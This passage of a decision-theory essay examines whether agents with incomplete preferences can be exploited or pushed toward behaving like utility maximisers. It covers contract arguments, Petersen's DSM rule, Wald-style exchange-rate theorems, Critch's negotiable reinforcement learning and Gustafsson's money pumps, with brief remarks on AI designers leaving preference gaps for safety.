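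The gain doesn't depend on these particular utilities. Overall, the contract replaces a 0.2 chance of mushroom with a 0.2 chance of pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Any utility function that ranks pepperoni above mushroom gives the contract a higher expected value, so an agent that follows the multi-utility rule strictly prefers it. This makes one dispute about the committee model less important. Petersen pointed out that Bradley's theorem represents an agent by all of its completions, and Wentworth replied that a few members would be enough, but the contract is better with either committee.

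### Which gaps leave room for a contract

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* when the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. These are the gaps that the small-improvement test detects. For A, A+ and B, let x be the probability that the contract makes the agent accept B for A, and let y be the probability that it makes the agent accept A+ for B. Raising x makes B more frequent, and raising y makes it less frequent. The contract can always keep B as frequent as it was before:

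1. Set x and y to 1 and compare the frequency of B with what it was under the veto rule.
2. If B is now less frequent, leave x at 1 and lower y. At y = 0, B would be more frequent than before. Since the frequency changes continuously, some value of y in between restores it.
3. If B is now more frequent, leave y at 1 and lower x until the original frequency returns.

In the pizza example, the frequency of anchovy is 0.4 + 0.2x − 0.4y. Setting both probabilities to 1 would lower it to 0.2, so x stays at 1 and y falls to 1/2, which brings the frequency back to 0.4. B is then exactly as frequent as before, so the only change is from A to A+.

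Preferences can also have gaps without being strongly incomplete. The options then fall into tiers, with no preferences within a tier and a strict preference between any two options in different tiers. A utility function can represent these preferences by giving every option in a tier the same number. The pizza contract produces such a case when the coin lands tails. David still refuses to give up anchovy for pepperoni, but both now rank above mushroom, so the pair act like someone who finds anchovy and pepperoni equally good.

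Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable. As long as any strong incompleteness remains, some further contract would improve on the current arrangement, so an agent with no improvements left to make must be a utility maximiser. They don't say which complete preferences it would end up with. That is a bargaining problem, and they assume the bargaining doesn't break down.

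### An agent that looks ahead

Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the loss. He proposed another rule, which he called Caprice, under which the agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, then picks freely among the rest. An agent that holds mushroom and knows both offers are coming therefore makes the first trade and ends with anchovy or pepperoni, so there is no mushroom outcome left for a contract to convert. DSM gives the same result. Petersen likewise traced the missed gain to the assumptions that the agent looks only one step ahead and that it keeps what it has unless it prefers something else.

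If the agent is too short-sighted to see the second trade, it misses out on pepperoni. But Thornley argues that it doesn't know it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell had noticed that their committee is inconsistent, since its members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that this could describe a short-sighted agent shaped by something more far-sighted, such as a designer, evolution or a training process. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted optimiser might fill the agent's gaps. But that is different from claiming that capable agents will fill their own gaps, and a designer who wants gaps for safety can leave them in.

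One commenter objected that Thornley's argument could also be used to excuse cyclic preferences. A short-sighted agent that pays to end up where it started satisfies its preferences at every step. The only reason we expect advanced agents to avoid this is that something has selected against the losses. This is a good objection to the claim that unnoticed losses don't matter. But selection strong enough to remove gaps in an agent's preferences would probably also produce foresight, and an agent with foresight can avoid these losses without filling its gaps.

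Thornley also doubts that filling a gap always helps a short-sighted agent. Suppose two money pumps are equally likely. In one, giving up A for B leads to an offer of A+. In the other, giving up B for A leads to an offer of B+. The agent sees only a choice between A and B, and picks A with probability p. It misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing it to A or to B doesn't help. But the example considers a commitment only at the first choice, and Wentworth and Lorell's contract can cover later ones. If the agent would otherwise pick each option with probability 0.5 at both steps, committing it to take A+ over B and B+ over A at the second step is better on every utility function.

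### Offers that may not come

Wentworth thought that Thornley had misidentified the problem. A far-sighted agent may still not know which trades it will be offered. When someone offers the pair anchovy for mushroom, the pair can't tell whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Small decision trees with known offers leave out this uncertainty.

Thornley answered by treating the first trade as a lottery. As in the earlier trade from A to B to A+, the agent must make the first trade if the later offer is likely enough (here, at least 50%), and may otherwise keep mushroom. Another commenter objected that keeping mushroom still can't turn out better than trading, since trading yields either pepperoni, which the agent prefers to mushroom, or anchovy, which it can't compare with mushroom. Thornley replied that ranking lotteries this way leads to cycles, as in Francis and Gustafsson's three-state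 example.

In Wentworth's setting, the pizza the agent holds when an offer arrives is also random. Suppose it depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, the agent holds mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. On tails, it holds anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

| Plan | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept anchovy, refuse pepperoni | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse anchovy, accept pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
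| Accept either offer | 2.5 | 2 |

Under the veto rule, the agent refuses both offers, but accepting both is better for David and for John. DSM compares whole plans, so it excludes the veto policy and permits the other three. Here DSM achieves the improvement that the contract was supposed to provide, even though the agent never knows in advance which offer it will get.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a better version of their contract would commit the agent to a policy instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas. The value of holding mushroom depends on what the agent might later trade it for. If many vegetarians want to trade sausage pizza for mushroom, mushroom is worth having, but less so as time runs out or if there turn out to be few vegetarians. A policy that specifies what to accept in each of these circumstances is a plan in Petersen's sense, and an agent following DSM chooses among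 such plans.

The contract also works only if both trades have some chance of occurring. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, John gets nothing in return for giving up his veto. Wentworth suspected that Thornley's counterexamples depend on this, because a small tree implicitly gives every trade it leaves out a probability of zero. Filling a gap then brings no gain or loss. Petersen replied that his theorems do not depend on the size of the tree. DSM therefore still avoids dominated plans in larger trees, but it can also exclude more plans when there are more trades. A general theorem about undominated policies addresses how closely the remaining plans resemble those of a utility maximiser.

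### Disagreements, costs and bad draws

John and David must also agree closely enough about which offers are likely. In the coin example, suppose John thinks heads has an 80% chance and David thinks it has a 20% chance. If John gives up his veto with probability x and David gives up his with probability y, David expects to gain 0.4x − 0.8y and John expects to gain 0.4y − 0.8x. These add up to −0.4x − 0.4y, so no contract of this form can appeal to both. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people who disagree about probabilities can bet against each other, which might make a deal possible. The problem doesn't arise for the agent in Petersen's theorems, whose utility functions all share one set of probabilities.

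The members might also object to the contract itself, because negotiating takes effort and someone might dislike deciding dinner by coin flip. In the pizza example, if this made either person worse off by more than 0.2, the contract would no longer be better for both. A one-off burden matters less if the contract covers many offers, so this objection is weak for an agent with a long future. It is stronger if the agent values its gaps for their own sake.

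Another complaint is that a random completion still misses gains on some draws. A commenter gave an example in which offers to trade anchovy for pepperoni arrive three times as often as offers to trade mushroom for anchovy. Under the contract, the agent always accepts anchovy but accepts pepperoni only a third of the time. If one offer of each kind arrives, in the right order, the agent gets from mushroom to pepperoni on only a third of draws. Wentworth replied that the contract doesn't have to be the best one, as long as some contract improves on strongly incomplete preferences.

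The loss is also smaller than the complaint implies. On the other two thirds of draws the pair end with anchovy, and they don't prefer pepperoni to anchovy. They would lose out if most offers were of anchovy, because John would then sometimes keep his veto and leave them with mushroom. Even then, an agent that looked ahead would accept anchovy to reach pepperoni.

### A commitment the agent would prefer

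Petersen's challenge was to name a commitment that a DSM agent itself would strictly prefer. With the fair coin there is none, because DSM already rules out refusing both offers. A biased coin is a harder test. If heads has a 25% chance, the plans are worth:

| Plan | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Accept anchovy, refuse pepperoni | 3 | 1 |
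| Refuse anchovy, accept pepperoni | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Accept either offer | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Accept anchovy, and accept pepperoni one time in three | 2.75 | 1.5 |

None of the first four plans beats refusing both offers, so DSM permits the veto policy if the tree contains no random device. The randomised contract in the last row is better for both David and John. An agent that was going to refuse both offers would therefore strictly prefer to sign it, which is the kind of example Petersen asked for.

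But as with the uncertain offer of A-, DSM excludes the inferior plan once the tree includes the random device. The agent still doesn't have to sign, since the second, third and fourth plans remain permissible. The same holds for another critic's pump, which charges the agent a small fee to complete its preferences at the outset. The fee is worth paying only if the agent would otherwise sometimes end with A when it could have had A+. The critic withdrew the pump after realising that a Caprice agent wouldn't do this.

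Wentworth's supporters can respond that DSM agents have nothing to gain from a contract because they already behave like cooperating subagents. One critic made this argument, adding that the agent only has to notice that its preferences divide into several complete rankings and trade them off against each other, even if it isn't built out of subagents. Wentworth had likewise assumed, without working out the mathematics, that whenever subagents would make a deal, an agent with the same incomplete preferences would commit itself to the same behaviour. Under the multi-utility rule, his assumption is correct for deals that improve every function's expected value, because the agent strictly prefers any such deal to no deal.

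However, a DSM agent can choose plans that cooperating subagents would reject. With the fair coin, DSM permits the agent to accept anchovy and refuse pepperoni, which gives John a utility of 1. Under the veto rule he would get 1.5, so he would never sign a contract that led to this plan. Each bargaining subagent has a fallback it can insist on, whereas a DSM agent only avoids plans that are worse than another plan on at least one function and better on none. Petersen similarly replied that an agent free to choose X every time, Y every time or some of each doesn't look like the result of a negotiation over shares.

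### No reason to keep the gaps

Another commenter suggested that Caprice just fills the gaps in an agent's preferences as choices come up. Each choice the agent makes without a preference rules out some later choices, so it might as well complete its preferences at the start. Thornley replied that filling every gap this way would take a very wide range of choices, and the agent might never finish. But he conceded that the agent has no reason to object to filling its gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y will resist having this preference reversed, because it would then choose Y. If it instead has a gap between X and Y and comes to prefer X, it will choose X, which was already acceptable to it.

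Thornley had two ideas for dealing with this. One was an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling a gap often leads to choices between other options that look bad from the agent's current point of view. Thornley had heard only a short version and wasn't convinced. The other was to train the agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on it.

The contract argument is therefore a strong case against the veto rule but a much weaker one against gaps. An agent that compares whole plans, including randomised ones, can get the contract's gains without first adopting a complete ranking. But small incentives can be enough to remove its gaps unless it values having them. Suppose someone offers the agent a dollar to settle a gap between A and B in favour of A. The agent may decline and take B, since it also has a gap between A plus a dollar and B. If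 they instead offer a dollar for settling the gap either way, declining leaves the agent a dollar worse off whichever option it would have chosen, so DSM requires it to take the money.

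## Many risky offers and a single exchange rate

The pizza contract improves on one particular rule, under which a committee refuses any trade that a member dislikes. A more general argument applies to any agent that can randomise, even without a committee or a contract. Such an agent either acts as if there were a fixed exchange rate between its utility functions or passes up something better. This is probably the best reason to expect an agent with preference gaps to behave like one without them.

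### A hundred rounds of fruit

Lederman's consumer has a gap between keeping their current fruit and either of two trades: gaining four apples for two oranges, written (4, −2), or gaining four oranges for two apples, written (−2, 4). Lederman considers a single coin toss between the trades. Suppose instead that the consumer faces a hundred independent rounds. In each round, a fair coin determines which trade is on offer, and the consumer sees the offer before accepting or refusing it.

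The consumer may refuse any single offer taken alone. Refusing every offer leaves the consumer at (0, 0), while accepting every offer gains an average of one apple and one orange per round. If (4, −2) comes up k times in 100 rounds, a consumer who always accepts gains 6k − 200 apples and 400 − 6k oranges. Both totals are positive when k is between 34 and 66, which has a probability of about 99.9%. The probability that both totals are positive would be about 66% with ten rounds and 50% with two.

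So a consumer who always refuses almost certainly ends up with less of both fruits than they could have had, even though nobody exploited them and no single refusal went against their preferences.

As before, the consumer has two utility functions, each of which counts its favoured fruit three times as much as the other. The average results per round are:

| Policy | Fruit gained | Function favouring oranges | Function favouring apples |
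|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only (4, −2) | (2, −1) | −1 | 5 |
| Accept only (−2, 4) | (−1, 2) | 5 | −1 |
| Accept everything | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

Accepting everything beats refusing everything on both functions, so Petersen's rule, DSM, excludes refusing everything. This is true even with only one round, if the agent plans before it sees the offer. None of the other three policies beats another.

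Each of these three policies fits some exchange rate between the fruits. Refusing (4, −2) makes sense if an orange is worth at least two apples, and refusing (−2, 4) makes sense if an orange is worth at most half an apple. At any rate in between, the agent should accept both trades, and no rate justifies refusing both.

An agent also loses by using different exchange rates at different times. Suppose it accepts only (4, −2) in the first fifty rounds and only (−2, 4) in the last fifty. Either policy would be permissible if the agent followed it throughout. But by switching, the agent gains an average of 50 apples and 50 oranges, whereas it would have gained an average of 100 of each by accepting every offer.

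### Why an undominated plan has an exchange rate

The same is true of any finite decision tree and any finite set of utility functions, as long as the agent can randomise over its plans. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves this for statistical losses, and reversing the signs gives the proof for utilities.

Each plan p gives the agent a list x(p) of expected values, one for each of its utility functions. If the agent follows p with probability λ and q otherwise, its list is λx(p) + (1 − λ)x(q). The lists it can achieve therefore form a convex set, meaning the set contains the straight line between any two of its points.

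Let x* be an undominated list, meaning that no achievable list is at least as high as x* on every function and higher on at least one. The claim is that there are nonnegative weights for which x* has the highest weighted sum of any achievable list.

1. Add to the set every list that the agent could get by starting from an achievable one and throwing some utility away. The larger set is still convex.
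2. The list x* lies on the edge of this larger set. If it were inside, there would be room to increase every entry a little, so some achievable list would beat x* on every function.
3. A convex set has a supporting hyperplane at every point on its edge. With two functions, this is a straight line that touches the set at x* and has the whole set on one side. In symbols, there are weights w, not all zero, such that w · y ≤ w · x* for every list y in the larger set.
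4. None of the weights is negative. Throwing away an amount t of the first utility gives another list in the larger set, and its weighted sum is w · x* − tw₁. By step 3 this is no more than w · x*, so w₁ can't be below zero. The same goes for the other weights.
5. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1.

If the two functions in the fruit example have equal weights, accepting every trade scores 4, accepting only one kind of trade scores 2, and refusing every trade scores 0.

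Some of the weights may be zero, and the weighted sum may then fail to be a completion of the agent's preferences. For example, with all the weight on the first function, (3, 0) ties with (3, 1), although the agent strictly prefers (3, 1). If every weight is positive, the weighted sum keeps all of the agent's strict preferences, and any plan that maximises it is undominated. In a finite tree, the set of achievable lists has finitely many corners, so every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum with positive weights, and is therefore best according to some completion.

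The weights are an exchange rate between utility functions. They give a constant exchange rate between apples and oranges here only because both functions are linear in fruit. If extra apples became less valuable as the agent got more of them, the exchange rate between the fruits would change with the number of apples it had, even though the weights stayed the same.

### Statisticians and welfare economists

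Abraham Wald proved results of this kind when he founded statistical decision theory. In his setting, a statistician doesn't know which of several distributions produced the data. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule has an expected loss at least as low under every distribution and lower under some. A *Bayes rule* minimises the average expected loss for some prior, which assigns a probability to each distribution. Wald's complete class theorems show that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. If we replace the distributions with utility functions and the prior with weights, we get the result about plans.

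Polson and Zantedeschi call admissible rules "no-shame" rules because the objection to a dominated rule rests on the loss function that the analyst chose. The objection to refusing every trade likewise rests on the consumer's own utility functions.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, dealt with finitely many distributions and decisions, the case closest to a finite tree. Infinite problems are harder. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, weakened his earlier requirements that the set of distributions be compact and the losses continuous. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, note that without such strong assumptions, some admissible rules are not Bayes rules for any ordinary prior. They show that if the available rules form a convex set and priors can include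 infinitesimal weights, any admissible rule is optimal for a prior that gives every possibility at least an infinitesimal weight. An agent with infinitely many plans or utility functions might therefore have an exchange rate only if infinitesimal weights are allowed.

*A fungibility theorem* applies the same geometry to a single agent with several values, and contrasts the result with John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Harsanyi assumed that a group's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and showed that if the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. His theorem assumes complete preferences, so it can't show that an agent will come to have them. It does show that a plan that maximises no weighted sum of the agent's utilities fits no completion of the agent's preferences that satisfies expected utility theory.

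### Maximal but never best

The proof works only if the agent can randomise between plans. Suppose an agent has three plans, which score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on its two utility functions. None beats another, so all three are maximal. With weight w on the first function and 1 − w on the second, the plans score 3w, 3 − 3w and 1. One of the first two scores is always at least 1.5, so (1, 1) is never the best. If the agent can toss a fair coin between (3, 0) and (0, 3), the toss has expected scores of (1.5, 1.5), so (1, 1) is no longer maximal.

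The plan to accept an uncertain second offer of A- could be maximal in the same way, and using a random device improved on that plan too.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent may choose options like (1, 1). *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces maximality back to Aumann's work in the 1960s and names Peter Walley as its champion. Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule called *E-admissibility*. Both Walley and Levi studied agents whose beliefs are a set of probability distributions. Levi's rule permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of those distributions. For an agent with several utility functions, the equivalent rule permits an option only if it is best for at least one weighted average of them. Whether an option is permitted depends on the whole menu, so, unlike maximality, the rule doesn't give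 an incomplete ranking of the options.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the two rules with an example about a coin. All the agent knows is that the chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. These are three of its six options, along with a random mixture of two of them:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 |
| Hedged bet | 3 | 2 |
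| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Bet on tails with probability 20%, otherwise hedged bet | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The sure payment is maximal among the six options because no single alternative is better for every possible chance of heads. But it is never the best option, since the bet on tails is better if the chance of heads is below 40%, and the hedged bet is better otherwise. The mixture of these two bets is worth 2.4 on average however the coin lands, which is more than the sure payment of 2.35. Troffaes suggests that this may be a reason not to count the sure payment as optimal.

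Levi's rule never permits an option that scores lower than some mixture of the alternatives on every function. Any option it permits is best on some function, so on that function it scores at least as well as each alternative, and therefore as any average of them. The two rules agree when there are only two options, or when randomisation makes the set of options convex. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) gives a separate set of axioms for each rule, so someone who rejects randomisation can still compare the rules by asking which axioms are more plausible.

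Repeated offers can largely replace a random device. The more offers there are, the less it helps to defend preference gaps by denying that the agent has such a device, or by pointing out that Petersen's plans include a coin toss only if the tree does. Suppose the agent knows that it will choose among (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) twice, and that the values add up. Taking (1, 1) both times gives (2, 2), while taking (3, 0) once and (0, 3) once gives (3, 3). Over a hundred rounds, an undominated plan takes (1, 1) at most once, because replacing any two of them with one (3, 0) and one (0, 3) is better on both functions.

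### What the exchange rate leaves open

The theorem guarantees weights for each undominated plan, but the weights can differ between plans. Before the first round of fruit trades, the agent may accept everything, accept only (4, −2) or accept only (−2, 4). An agent that valued an orange at exactly one apple would have to accept everything.

The choice between these plans also passes the small-improvement test. Adding 0.1 to both scores of the plan that accepts only (4, −2) raises them to −0.9 and 5.1. The agent still prefers neither this improved plan nor the plan that accepts only (−2, 4), which scores 5 and −1. So the agent isn't indifferent between the original plans, and its preferences over plans remain incomplete, although each plan it may follow has a single exchange rate.

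When an agent can randomise over plans, the argument forces it to act, in whatever plan it follows, as if one completion of its preferences were correct, though its preferences don't settle which one. Once it has refused one (4, −2), it must accept every later (−2, 4), because no exchange rate justifies refusing both. An observer who saw the first refusal could predict the later acceptances by treating the agent's preferences as complete.

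Wentworth describes an agent that settles on a complete ranking at the first moment. In trees without a random device, this description doesn't fit some of the plans that DSM permits. With randomisation, it fits all of them. This is discouraging for anyone who wanted preference gaps to affect how an agent behaves over a long, foreseen series of choices.

The single rate applies only to choices the agent's plan covers. Suppose the agent expects only fifty rounds and accepts only (4, −2) in them, but fifty more follow. If it treats these as a new problem, it may accept only (−2, 4) in them. Its total is then the same as if it had planned to switch rates, even though neither plan was dominated when the agent adopted it.

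Randomising between permitted plans can also be a mistake. Suppose the agent tosses a coin before the first round to decide whether to accept only (4, −2) or only (−2, 4). Each policy is permissible, but the toss is worth 2 per round on both functions, while accepting everything is worth 4. If the toss is part of the agent's plan, DSM excludes that plan. This is awkward for Thornley's view that an agent without a preference chooses sometimes one option and sometimes the other. The agent can do this with two isolated options, but if it does so with whole plans, it may give up something it prefers.

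The weights don't always determine the policy, either. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them and want a *Pareto optimal* policy, meaning one that no alternative beats for both of them. Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, but several policies can tie for the highest sum. With equal weights, for example, policies that give the parties expected utilities of (3, 0) and (0, 3) tie, as does every random mixture of the two. An agent that always tossed a fair coin between them might do so because it cared about balance, and the weights would not explain that choice.

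Critch also points out that ignoring one party entirely is Pareto optimal, though nobody would expect two nations to agree to it. Choosing the weights is a separate bargaining problem, in which each party compares a proposal with what it would get without an agreement, but a DSM agent has no such fallback.

### Weights that shift with beliefs

So far, all the utility functions have used the same probabilities. Critch's main result concerns parties that disagree about what the machine will observe. In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance of looking green. Bob thinks it has a 10% chance of looking red and a 90% chance of looking green.

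They could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives each of them 20. They could also tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Given their own beliefs, each expects 27 from the second policy, so both prefer it.

A robot with fixed weights on the two utilities can't do as well for both people. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it splits the cake whatever colour it sees. It always gives her the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, and always gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third. At exactly one third or two thirds, two divisions tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

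To be Pareto optimal, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability they assigned to what it observed. Suppose the weights start equal and the cake looks red. Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so hers becomes nine times as large as his. Giving her the whole cake then has a weighted value of 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

Critch proves this by imagining a hidden coin, weighted in proportion to the starting weights. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility matters, and if it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. A Pareto optimal policy is an optimal policy for this imaginary problem, and the weights shift by ordinary Bayesian updating about how the coin landed. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the robot's observations are not evidence about the coin, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

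The same can happen inside one agent if, contrary to Petersen's assumption, its utility functions are paired with different probabilities. If the agent follows an undominated plan, its exchange rate may then change as evidence comes in. Someone who estimated the rate from its early choices would then mispredict its later ones. The agent's original plan still maximises one weighted sum, so the changes in the rate don't bring back its preference gaps.

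### Agents that reject Independence

The proof assumes that the value of a mixture of two plans is the average of the plans' values. This holds under the multi-utility rule, but an agent that rejects Independence might not value mixtures this way. The theorem therefore does not show that such an agent's plans have an exchange rate.

Lederman's alternative theory gives up Independence to keep Negative Dominance. In this theory, the consumer has a gap between the current stock and a single toss between the two trades. With a longer series of tosses, some possible results contain more of both fruits than the current stock, so Negative Dominance no longer forbids a preference for accepting the whole series.

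Lederman's theory requires the agent to prefer accepting everything over a hundred rounds to refusing everything, although Lederman does not discuss repeated offers. Suppose we reduce the larger total in each possible result of accepting everything until it equals the smaller one, so that a gain of 130 apples and 70 oranges becomes a gain of 70 of each. The reduced lottery is never better than the original, so by Stochastic Dominance the agent prefers the original. All the prizes in the reduced lottery have equal numbers of apples and oranges, so the agent can rank every pair of them. Under Lederman's theory, the reduced lottery is then worth its average, which is about 76 of each fruit. The agent prefers that to its current stock, so it must also prefer accepting everything. The same reasoning already works with six rounds.

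It also rules out using two exchange rates, as in the earlier plan of accepting only (4, −2) for the first fifty rounds and only (−2, 4) for the last fifty. Raising the smaller number in each result to equal the larger one can only improve this plan, yet the improved version averages about 62 of each fruit, which is still less than 76. So the agent must prefer accepting everything to this plan too, and this conclusion doesn't require Independence.

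Over many independent rounds, the totals are usually close to their averages, so there is little room for disagreement about how to value the risk. Rejecting Independence is therefore a better defence of preference gaps when the agent faces a single large gamble than when it faces many small ones. The defence could still work for an agent that cared mainly about the worst possible result. Such an agent might refuse all hundred trades because accepting them would carry a tiny chance of losing 200 oranges.

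## Money pumps against gaps and unknown probabilities

The exchange-rate argument shows how closely an agent with preference gaps may come to resemble one without them, but it does not show that anyone can force a loss on such an agent, which Gustafsson thinks is possible. In the trade from A to B to A-, the agent could always stop at B. *Money-Pump Arguments* adds further offers and a principle of precaution, so that the agent has to pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent knows all the offers in advance, so the pump does not depend on risk.

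### Four offers

The agent holds the accounting job A. Let A-- be the same job after two pay cuts, and let B- be the clowning job after one:

| | A-- | A- | A | B- | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| u2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | -10 | -9 |

A gap separates every version of accounting from every version of clowning. The exploiter offers to swap the agent's A for A-, then for A--, then for B, and finally for B-, stopping as soon as the agent accepts. If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps A.

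The precaution principle tells the agent not to choose an option that might turn out worse than the alternative if the alternative could not turn out worse than it. "Might" covers every result the agent could reach without making an irrational choice later. Reasoning backwards from the last offer:

1. When the exploiter offers B-, the agent has a gap between B- and A, so it might accept or refuse.
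2. When he offers B, accepting secures B. Refusing might lead to B-, which is worse than B, or to A, which is no better than B. By the precaution principle, the agent accepts.
3. When he offers A--, the agent therefore expects to get B if it refuses. It has a gap between A-- and B, so it might do either.
4. When he offers A-, refusing might lead to A--, which is worse than A-, or to B, which is no better. The agent accepts.

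The agent has taken a pay cut to stay in a job it could have kept at full salary. If small sums never close the gap, Gustafsson can chain such pumps together, and the agent will then pay a large sum at the start to make the exploiter go away.

The pump works only if the gap remains after a small pay cut to either career. Gustafsson assumes that rational gaps are symmetrical in this way, because whatever makes two careers hard to compare should also prevent a small change to either one from settling the comparison. The agent with u1 and u2 meets this condition.

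### Why be so cautious?

Gustafsson derives the precaution he needs from the two-step trade:

1. Trading A for B and then B for A-, knowing that both offers were coming, is irrational as a sequence.
2. If a sequence is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
3. Taking A- over B is not the irrational choice. A is out of reach by then, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A-.
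4. So giving up A was irrational, at least if the agent went on to take A-. But whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. Giving up A was therefore irrational even if the agent would have stopped at B.

Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to step 2, in which an agent is undecided between two rankings similar to those of u1 and u2. One ranking supports giving up A for B and the other supports giving up B for A-, so neither trade is irrational on its own, but making both is. Gustafsson replies that the example relies on a short-sighted agent. He adds that a ban on the whole sequence doesn't help an agent unless it rules out some choice at the time of choosing.

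The more common objection is that the agent can choose well later. It can keep A throughout or take B when the exploiter offers it, and neither choice violates its preferences. Refusing A- is dangerous only if the agent later accepts something worse, and whether it does so is entirely under its control.

Gustafsson anticipates a version of this objection in which the agent is certain that it will break ties in a way that avoids the worse options. He answers that certainty doesn't help, because his derivation assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs. The objection succeeds only if the tie-breaking rule makes it irrational to take the worse option when the time comes, and that contradicts step 3.

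Step 3 rests on Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that a choice should depend only on the options still open. Gustafsson compares caring about the lost A to caring about a sunk cost. DSM violates separability by design. In the four-offer tree, only A and B are maximal, and Petersen's results for trees without chance events guarantee that an agent following DSM ends with one of them. If the agent reaches the offer of B-, it refuses, because B- was never an acceptable result. A resolute agent also avoids the money pump, by choosing A or B at the start and sticking to that choice.

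Those results cover every finite series of known offers, so the exploiter needs an argument that the agent is not permitted to follow DSM, rather than a cleverer series. The sunk-cost comparison gives some support for this but isn't decisive, because an agent with complete preferences usually loses nothing by ignoring the past, while an agent with gaps can lose a great deal. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a similar objection to the book's pump against cyclic preferences, which an agent could avoid by looking at the whole decision tree.

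Rabinowicz takes a middle position. In an abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Money pump argument'*, he grants that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to actions one at a time. On that view, an agent with gaps in its preferences may protect itself by being resolute, but it isn't irrational if it doesn't.

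Even if we accept all of Gustafsson's premises, his conclusion is only about what rationality requires. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes this conclusion from the prediction that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. It also points out that money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

### Adding chance to the pump

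Suppose the exploiter makes his last offer, of B-, only with probability t. An agent that refuses B and would accept B- then faces a lottery that yields B- with probability t and A otherwise. This lottery is worth 1 + 8t on u1 and 1 - 11t on u2, while B is worth 10 on u1 and -9 on u2. The lottery is always worse than B on u1, but it is better on u2 when t is below 10/11.

When t is lower than that, nothing the agent risks by refusing B is worse than B, so the precaution principle no longer requires it to accept. Since it might then keep A, accepting A- or A-- at the earlier steps is worse than a result the agent might reach by refusing, and no result of refusing is worse than either of them. The principle therefore forbids the pay cut it previously required. With these numbers, a 10% doubt about the final offer is enough to stop the pump. If the pay cut from B to B- were a hundredth as large,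 a doubt of slightly over 0.1% would be enough.

The same arithmetic applies if the agent attaches a probability to its own future choices. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of accepting B-, it has a gap between B and the gamble of refusing B. Under the precaution principle, such probabilities don't matter, so a remote chance of choosing badly is treated like a serious one. One critic compares this to claiming that a banana is better than a gamble that almost certainly yields an apple but has a tiny chance of yielding a slightly worse banana. That would make sense if apples and bananas were equally good, because the tiny chance would break the tie, but an agent with a gap between them doesn't consider them tied.

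Uncertainty also weakens the case against the two-step trade. Gustafsson's basic principle forbids the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, but a gamble between A- and B is not simply A with a pay cut. His precaution principle forbids the swap only when the second offer is at least 90% likely. At the same threshold, DSM allows the swap but makes the agent refuse A-.

None of this defends gaps if one accepts another of Gustafsson's principles, that preferences are irrational everywhere if they force an irrational choice in even one possible situation. A possible exploiter who is certain to make all four offers is then enough to make gaps irrational, however unlikely the agent is to meet him. But this argument depends on the offers being certain, and chance makes the agent safer from exploitation.

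Martin Peterson made a related argument about risky options in 2015. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, Prospectism, Hare's version of the multi-utility approach, permits a series of choices that the agent knows will end in a sure loss. Kim Kaivanto replied in 2017 with a refinement that uses the rankings induced by all the coherent completions and is immune to Peterson's pump. DSM instead restricts the agent's plans without changing the ranking of lotteries.

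### Gaps that come from beliefs

So far the agent has known the odds, and the gaps in its preferences have come from its tastes. Petersen's theorems assume precise beliefs for this reason. But an agent that cares only about money can also have gaps if it doesn't know how likely the outcomes are.

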